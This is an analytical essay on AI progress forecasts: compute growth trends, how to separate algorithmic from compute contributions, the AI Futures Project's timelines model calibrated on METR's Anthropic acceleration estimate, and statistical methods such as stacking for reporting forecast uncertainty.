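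## Compute trends and the split between compute and algorithms

Training compute has a natural scale, the number of arithmetic operations, which should make its growth easier to forecast than capability. Yet published estimates of its doubling time range from 3.4 months to more than two years. Even a perfect record of compute would not show how much of AI progress compute had caused, because algorithms were improving in the same years.

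### One trend or two

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays Go. OpenAI based the trend on 15 systems. According to a caption that AI Impacts quotes, OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute.

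Growth then stalled. The researcher Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the ratio would have been roughly 500.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) explained both results with a larger data set of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They saw training compute for ordinary systems growing at a steady rate from about 2010 and, from late 2015, a separate group of very large systems that started 100 to 1,000 times higher. OpenAI's line ran from the ordinary group to the large one, so OpenAI counted the jump between them as growth. Removing a hundredfold jump from the 300,000-fold increase leaves a doubling time of about 5.4 months, close to the rate for ordinary systems. Lyzhov compared two systems that were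 both in the large group.

| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth in five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 200,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 16 | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 67-fold |

The start date hardly affected the result for ordinary systems, whose training compute doubled every 5.6 or 5.7 months whether the trend began in 2010 or 2012. Separating large systems from ordinary ones had a much larger effect. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. They were not confident in the distinction, and when they looked only at record-setting systems, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

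The slow trend for very large systems did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. It also estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The slow trend, which doubled every 9.9 months, was at about 8 × 10²³ operations at the start of 2022 and would have reached only 1.5 × 10²⁵ by Grok 4's release in July 2025. A record run will always lie above a trend through typical large systems, but that probably doesn't explain why Grok 4 used about 33 times as much compute as the trend predicted.

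Chip supply, the length of training runs and spending could each limit the growth of training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, which is slower than the growth of training compute. The leading developers can sustain this gap for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, of which they probably still have less than half, according to Epoch AI. Their training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects longer runs to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, a limit that developers may reach in about 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. Spending on compute is still growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per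 year*, estimates that OpenAI's is growing threefold.

### Training runs smaller than outsiders thought

Most companies keep their training compute secret, so many recent points on these trends are outsiders' estimates. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification from Anthropic that this figure includes both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the training that follows. A reply to that post notes that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

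An error that inflates every compute estimate by the same factor would not affect the doubling time. But if analysts have overestimated compute only for the newest systems, they have also overestimated growth. Epoch AI's trend covers roughly a 10,000-fold increase since 2020. If the newest estimates are three times too high and the oldest are right, the true increase is about 3,300-fold, and growth is about 4.1-fold a year instead of fivefold.

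Analysts also have to decide which operations to count. Pretraining once took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, but developers now rely heavily on later training and on data generated by other models, and official counts often leave out the compute used for these. That compute can have a large effect on capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

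Revising our estimates of past compute should also change our estimates of how much algorithms contributed. When OpenAI published its compute trend in 2018, many readers took the rapid growth as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the data could easily support the opposite conclusion. *On AI and Compute* explains that if past systems used more compute than we thought, algorithms must have contributed less, unless we had also underrated the systems' capability. Kaplan's disclosure has the opposite effect, because it shows that the Claude models took less compute than outsiders believed. Estimates of their capability haven't changed, so something else contributed more, and Kaplan credits algorithmic progress.

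### Two explanations of the same progress

Suppose P is progress in orders of magnitude, for example the logarithm of the time horizon, and that

P = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × years

Here a is the progress from each tenfold increase in compute, and b is the yearly progress from everything else, mainly better algorithms. If compute has grown by a steady g orders of magnitude a year, then

progress per year = ag + b

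Past data determine the sum ag + b, but not a or b separately. Take g = 0.6, which means that compute quadruples each year. An analyst who believes that a = 1 and b = 0.48 gets growth of 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, or about twelvefold, and so does one who believes that a = 0.5 and b = 0.78. Their fits to past data are identical, and their forecasts are too, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate.

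| Compute growth over the next five years | Progress if a = 1, b = 0.48 | Progress if a = 0.5, b = 0.78 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 0.6 a year | 5.4 | 5.4 | None |
| Halves to 0.3 a year | 3.9 | 4.65 | 0.75, or 5.6 times |
| Stops | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.5, or about 32 times |

If compute growth changes from g to g′, the new rate of progress is the old rate minus a × (g − g′), where a is the progress contributed by each unit of compute growth. The forecaster therefore only needs to know a, and not even that if compute stays on trend. But a can't be determined from the overall rate of past progress alone, just as the flow of each of two streams can't be determined from a gauge that measures only their combined flow.

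Compute has never grown perfectly steadily, so regression can estimate a from the departures from trend. The standard error of that estimate is roughly σ/(s√n), where σ is the noise in measured progress, s is the typical distance of compute from its trend, and n is the number of systems. With 20 frontier systems, a σ of 0.3 and an s of 0.1, the standard error is 0.67, far too large to distinguish an a of 1 from an a of 0.5. If the sample also includes much smaller systems, so that s is 1, the standard error falls to 0.07.

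Errors in the compute estimates also bias the regression, which treats them as real departures from the trend. Suppose compute truly varies around its trend by 0.1 orders of magnitude, and analysts' estimates contain independent errors of the same size, about 26%. The regression's estimate of a will then average half the true value. If the true values are a = 1 and b = 0.48, the estimates will average a = 0.5 and b = 0.78. Adding more systems of the same kind would make analysts more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

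### Small models and late adopters

To separate the effect of compute from that of time, researchers need systems that lie well off the trend, such as models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data. Only compute differs between these models, so the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is a direct measure of *a*.

Late adopters also provide evidence about a and b. These developers reach a given capability after the leaders, usually with less compute. Scher mentions Qwen2.5-72B, which was slightly better than the recently released Llama-3.1-405B despite using much less compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls by b/a orders of magnitude a year, which is threefold under the analyst's first pair of values and 36-fold under the second. We can therefore get the ratio of b to a from late adopters, and combine it with the known sum to determine both values.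 This evidence can mislead if late adopters train on a stronger model's outputs, because their compute totals don't include the compute behind those outputs.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted several equations of this general kind to hundreds of language models. Their preferred equation implied that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). A different equation gave 8.6 months. But most of the language models came from developers who were increasing compute and improving algorithms at the same time. Parker Whitfill later argued that systems with more compute also tended to be more efficient, and that correcting for this might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

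Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated *a* separately in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Then they measured how capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to algorithms. The table converts their results to tenfold increases in compute and combines them with Epoch AI's growth rate for compute of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

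| Family | Gain per tenfold compute (a) | Yearly gain from algorithms (b) | Total yearly gain | Five-year gain if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2.0 |

The total is almost the same in every row because any progress not attributed to compute is attributed to algorithms. The forecasts without compute growth differ by up to 0.7 points, about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Under the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between their scale and METR's, this gap is a 13-fold difference in time horizon.

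Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. The algorithmic rates in both of the analyst's pairs fall within that range. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the high figure from Llama 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. Their share is 44% under the analyst's first pair and 72% under the second.

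### Algorithms that need scale

Both studies assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one improvement at a time. The researchers trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

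Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

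Larger experiments explained much of the gap. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening advantage to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scales: the move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text.

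The extrapolation is long, from models with at most 29 million parameters to runs of about 10²² operations. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers well and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Still, the experiments show why an ablation at one size cannot measure b for all sizes, and why researchers have to repeat it at several.

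If the result holds, growth in compute causes some of the algorithmic progress that analysts attribute to the passage of time. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, the measured advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. The same sequence of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore record steady algorithmic progress and wrongly expect it to continue after compute stopped growing.

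*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which capability is the product of algorithms and compute, as in the usual model, until algorithms overtake compute. From then on, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. If compute has always stayed ahead, the two models fit history equally well. The paper also offers another interpretation of the experiments. Developers may have invented algorithms that suit large scales because they expected their compute to keep growing. If compute had been flat, they might have looked for a different kind of algorithm.

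Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many algorithmic gains depend on scale but thinks this has little effect on AI companies' own measurements, because the companies probably compare new algorithms with those of a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only 1.5-fold in three months, so these comparisons should have little of the distortion that comes from using a decade-old LSTM as the baseline. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

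### If compute growth slows

In the equation with a and b, algorithms keep improving at the same rate regardless of compute growth. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiments drive algorithmic progress, so when compute growth halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too. This in effect assigns all past progress to a, which becomes 1.8 in the worked example, and sets b to zero. Five years with half the compute growth would then bring 2.7 orders of magnitude of progress, less than either analyst expected, and there would be no progress if compute stopped growing.

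Their forecast depends heavily on this assumption. They estimate that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the time horizon. If compute growth halved but algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to only about nine, rather than the 14 in their model. Over five years, horizons would grow about 90-fold, compared with 20-fold in their model and 380-fold on the old trend.

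The same assumption lengthens the delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast from OpenAI's spending projections. The delays are longer at 80% reliability than at 50% because AI systems will cover less of the distance to an 80% milestone before compute growth slows. They also sketched a version in which human researchers help improve algorithms. Progress would slow less if the number of researchers kept growing at its old rate, but they consider it plausible that hiring and compute growth would slow together.

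Their comparison of models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families supports only part of this account. When they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data, the relationship between compute and time horizon became closer to linear, and a single slope explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%. Because models within a family share the same algorithms, the comparison can measure the effect of training compute but not whether new algorithms depend on more experiments.

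Anthropic's disclosure has the same limit. According to a guess in the reply to backslashN, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that is right, Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours with at most a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, whose horizon was 110 minutes. xAI may have used its compute less efficiently, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless something other than training compute matters a lot. The gap also conflicts with a simplifying assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model, that training takes a constant share of all research compute.

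It does not refute their claim about experiments, because Anthropic was quadrupling its total spending on compute each year while making these gains. A developer that kept its training runs small and also stopped expanding its experiments would provide a much better test.

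## An AI timelines model filtered by new evidence

Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out the possibility that AI systems might speed up AI research without needing more compute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, built its model around that possibility. In November 2026 the group calibrated the model to a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate and got much earlier dates. Very few simulations matched, so the new dates come from a small and unusual subset.

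### How the model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the version from December 2025. The main inputs are a leading developer's compute, its research staff and METR's time horizons. The model combines training compute and better algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute, and follows the developer through three stages:

1. AI systems take over programming. The stage ends with an "automated coder", a system so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
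2. AI systems improve at "research taste", which means choosing good experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher and makes the others unnecessary.
3. AI systems do all the research and improve their successors.

In every stage, better AI systems write the code for experiments faster and choose better experiments, which improves the algorithms and so produces better AI systems. This feedback is limited because good ideas get harder to find and experiments need compute, which faster coding does not supply. If research taste improves fast enough to outweigh these limits, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise the speedup fades until the company gets more compute. The simulations produce both outcomes from the same equations with different parameter values.

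Data support some of those values, and "the rest are intuitive guesses". Each forecaster therefore assigns probability distributions to the uncertain parameters. The computer draws a value from each distribution, simulates the future, and repeats this many times to produce an ensemble. The forecasters then adjust the result for anything they think the model leaves out.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the automated coder, assuming that developers go as fast as they can:

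| Forecaster | P10 | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model and a body of evidence, yet their medians span more than two years and their P90s span forty.

### How much easier each doubling gets

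The model originally used METR's trend to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. The forecasters guessed what time horizon such a system would need, then calculated when effective compute would be high enough to reach it. That guess can change quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. This change, together with a faster doubling time and newer data, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

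Another parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. The authors expect doublings to get easier, because an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time.

Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily. If every doubling takes equally long, the horizon reaches a year of work (2,000 hours) in 30 months and 125 years of work in 57 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches those levels in 22 and 31 months, and becomes infinite after 40 months. The two curves complete their third doubling only about five weeks apart, and METR's measurements are too rough to detect that difference.

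When a critic set this parameter to no easing in the December version, the model forecast an automated coder in 2042 instead of the authors' 2032. A computational physicist had found the same weakness in the model behind *AI 2027*. Two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, fitted METR's data closely, but by 2030 the time horizon was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other.

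The authors accept the point. In August they wrote that disagreement about this parameter can lead to "vastly different predictions", and they added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

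This method depends much less on whether growth is exponential, but it needs a reliable starting value for uplift. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting value of 1.2 gives May 2029 and 4 gives September 2027. The authors found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, though they had chosen the settings for all three.

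### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

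METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis of the index | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
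| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

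Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

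### Keeping the runs that match

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (If AI contributes 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

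The authors estimated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They had previously found that progress was slower than in that scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August the group's estimate was 70–90%. AI systems could be behind the scenario in what they can do but ahead of it in how much they speed up research, though the two findings are somewhat hard to reconcile.

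The authors left the model and its parameter distributions as they were and kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, much as in rejection sampling. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They also tried several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
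| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| A small model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if progress can accelerate without more compute | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

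The filtered model gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further speed-ups from automation. AI systems in its surviving runs also tend to have better research taste already. In the median case, their taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. This estimate is a by-product of the filter. Nobody had measured it, but people inside the companies could check it now.

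Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, made the predicted dates later. The November value alone sets the size of the speed-up in that month but not how fast it is growing. Many runs with a value of 1.7 in November are rising very steeply, and requiring a value of 1.2 in May rules out the steepest.

The authors used more than the filtered median to make their overall forecast, which is that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The simpler methods support a date in 2027 or 2028, but they are not independent checks, since several rely on the same year of data from Anthropic.

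### Forecasting from the tail

Out of 10,000 simulations drawn from Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 400 would have reached a speed-up of 1.7. Running more simulations would produce more that reach it, but would not make them more trustworthy, because a forecaster who sets a parameter's distribution thinks mostly about its likely values. The extreme values follow from whatever mathematical shape the forecaster picks.

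Suppose two analysts agree that a parameter has a P10 of 7.4, a P50 of 10 and a P90 of 12.6. One uses a normal distribution and the other a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails. New evidence then rules out everything below 14. The first analyst keeps 2.3% of the draws, averaging 14.7, and the second keeps 4.1%, averaging 15.6. On average, the second analyst's remaining draws are about twice as far above the cut-off, even though both analysts started with the same percentiles.

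Errors in the measurement also matter far more when the prior gives the result a low probability. Suppose the prior chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 is 4%, and that such a speed-up would always lead METR to an estimate like the one it made. The posterior then depends on how often a smaller speed-up would have led METR to the same estimate:

| Chance of the same estimate if the true speed-up was smaller | Posterior chance of at least 1.7 |
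|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 20% | 17% |

Filtering on 1.7 treats the speed-up as known, as in the top row. METR said it would not be surprised by a total near 1.3, which suggests that one of the lower rows fits better. A speed-up of 1.4 or 1.5 would also have been a surprise and brought the dates forward, but by less. The possibility of error would matter little to someone whose prior chance was 30%, because even a 5% error rate would leave a posterior of 90%. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, so he can reasonably trust it more than someone relying on the August model could.

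A result that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Filtering the runs doesn't reveal this, just as applying Bayes' rule didn't reveal that the two streams could not have produced the gauge's reading. If Anthropic sped up for a reason that the AI Futures model omits, the runs that pass the filter are the ones whose parameters happen to reproduce its effect. Those runs would match what happened in November, but their later predictions could all be wrong.

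Lifland and colleagues treated the miss as a failure of their model and considered both different parameter values and changes to the model itself as explanations. They called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns AI systems that are almost automated coders. If only the parameter values were wrong, the filter may have corrected them, but if the equations were wrong, the February date comes from a model that its authors would no longer use.

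### Other ways to explain the speed-up

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if growth in training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so the company needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the figure today to perhaps 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at a factor of 12.

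Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers such numbers implausible. At a sevenfold speed-up, the same kind of reasoning implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working only about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

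That comparison probably errs in the opposite direction. OpenAI asked about the advantage over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, rather than over having no AI. Its researchers may also gain less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat above 1.1, but the survey shows how much the answer depends on how the question is asked.

Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments played a large role, and METR did not rule it out as a cause. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply, such a doubling would leave a factor of about 1.5 out of METR's 1.9 for AI and everything else. Tadepalli has no measurement of Anthropic's experiments, and argues only that a company would be foolish not to give more compute to researchers who had become more productive.

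Another explanation doesn't involve help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI systems were then too weak to have caused this speedup. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year but did so by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

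The shape of Anthropic's curve is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the first Claude Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the points quite well. METR had rejected a jump without faster growth. Mowshowitz notes that this simpler explanation is consistent with the public models, and that only the unreleased ones rule it out.

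The explanations imply different futures. A late gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic's scores rising at a new but steady rate. If AI systems are doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising. A year of scores from a single company is too little data to tell the explanations apart.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up, which suggests a smaller effect. Tadepalli adds that the company's newest models have nevertheless largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be odd if automated research now decided who leads. But Tadepalli concedes that Anthropic may still have much stronger unreleased models. Naam finds that the time horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. This is evidence against the scenario's horizons, but it does not measure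 how much AI speeds up a company's research.

### Acting on the result

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors but doubted these would overturn the main conclusions. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals, and that a company that let a misaligned one build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. They therefore want developers to pause or substantially slow down, ideally all together, until governments reach an international agreement.

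This case does not depend on the February date. If the true date were late 2027 or mid-2028, there would still be little time to negotiate. Anthropic has also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

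Tadepalli replies that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, and that forecasting AI that beats experts at everything requires a further step. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI research can't supply, and METR didn't measure whether it does. Tadepalli also thinks people have been too quick to move their forecasts in one direction, because they reacted strongly to METR's report and much less to the figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

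Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) also separates the two questions but draws a less sceptical conclusion. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of compute blocks any large gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still take effect later.

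If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of February 2027, about half of the runs that survived the filter will have been wrong, and the authors can filter the remaining runs again.

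## How to report the uncertainty left after calibration

The AI Futures Project published its filtered date alongside several simpler extrapolations, so readers could see how much the date depended on the method. Statisticians and reservoir engineers have other ways to show the uncertainty that remains after a good fit. Each has a drawback, and some are practical only for forecasters with a long record or a fast model.

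### Each model first, then a mixture

A mixture forecast is a weighted average of the probabilities from several models. If one model gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the forecaster weights them three to one, the mixture gives 65%. Someone who sees only the 65% can't tell whether the models disagreed and can't try other weights. The forecaster should publish each model's forecast and weight along with the mixture.

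The traditional way to set the weights is Bayesian model averaging, which uses the posterior probability that each model is true:

weight of a model ∝ p(data | model) × prior probability of the model

The first factor is the probability the model gave the data before calibration, averaged over the prior for its parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes two weaknesses of weighting models this way. One is that the weights depend on details of the prior that barely affect the forecast. Suppose the data show that a parameter lies between −1 and 1. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 leaves the estimate almost unchanged but cuts the model's weight about tenfold.

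The other weakness of model averaging is that it assumes one of the models is true. Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and offered eight candidate models with whole-number means from 1 to 8. Each observation raises the odds of the model at 3 over the one at 4 by about 10% on average, so after 100 observations the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1, and model averaging gives almost all the weight to a model that is wrong.

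Stacking instead chooses the weights that make the mixture itself predict best. It maximises

Σ log(w₁p₁(yᵢ) + w₂p₂(yᵢ) + …)

where p₁(yᵢ) is the probability that model 1 gives to observation i after calibration on all the others, and the weights w are positive or zero and add up to 1. In the same test, stacking kept a combination of candidates and predicted new data better than model averaging, except in very small samples. It also handles duplicates better. Adding a second copy of a candidate gives it a double share under model averaging, but does not change the stacked forecast.

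Stacking needs plenty of data, and Yao and colleagues found that its estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Korenblit's stacking weights of 64% for a bent trend and 36% for a straight one are only a rough guide, because the two trends fitted almost equally well.

Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid weights by building one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, compares four growth curves. Its power law contains the straight line, which is a power law with an exponent of 1, but not a curve that levels off. A model that contained all four would take more work to build and calibrate.

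### What the data changed

A forecaster can run a model twice, first with parameters drawn from the prior and then with parameters drawn from the posterior, and report both forecasts side by side. If the P10 and P90 for a predicted date are 2029 and 2036 before calibration and 2029 and 2035 after it, the forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's initial opinion.

Comparing the prior with the posterior would show when the data barely changed a forecast, as with Moss's singularity date. The data were more informative about the power law, which allowed growth to be slower than exponential, a possibility the posterior did not support.

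This takes little extra computation for ensemble methods, which start from a sample of the prior anyway. Other methods need one extra set of runs. A more thorough check repeats the whole calibration with a second reasonable prior, which Moss lists among the steps left undone. A large change from prior to posterior shows only that the data influenced the forecast. The forecast can still be wrong, as in the example of the unmapped spring.

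### The highest and lowest forecasts that still fit

An ensemble may miss the extreme forecasts that the data allow, because no member happens to land near them. van Essen, Kahrobaei and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of lower and upper bounds of predicted production from history-matched models*, searched for the extremes directly, in two steps:

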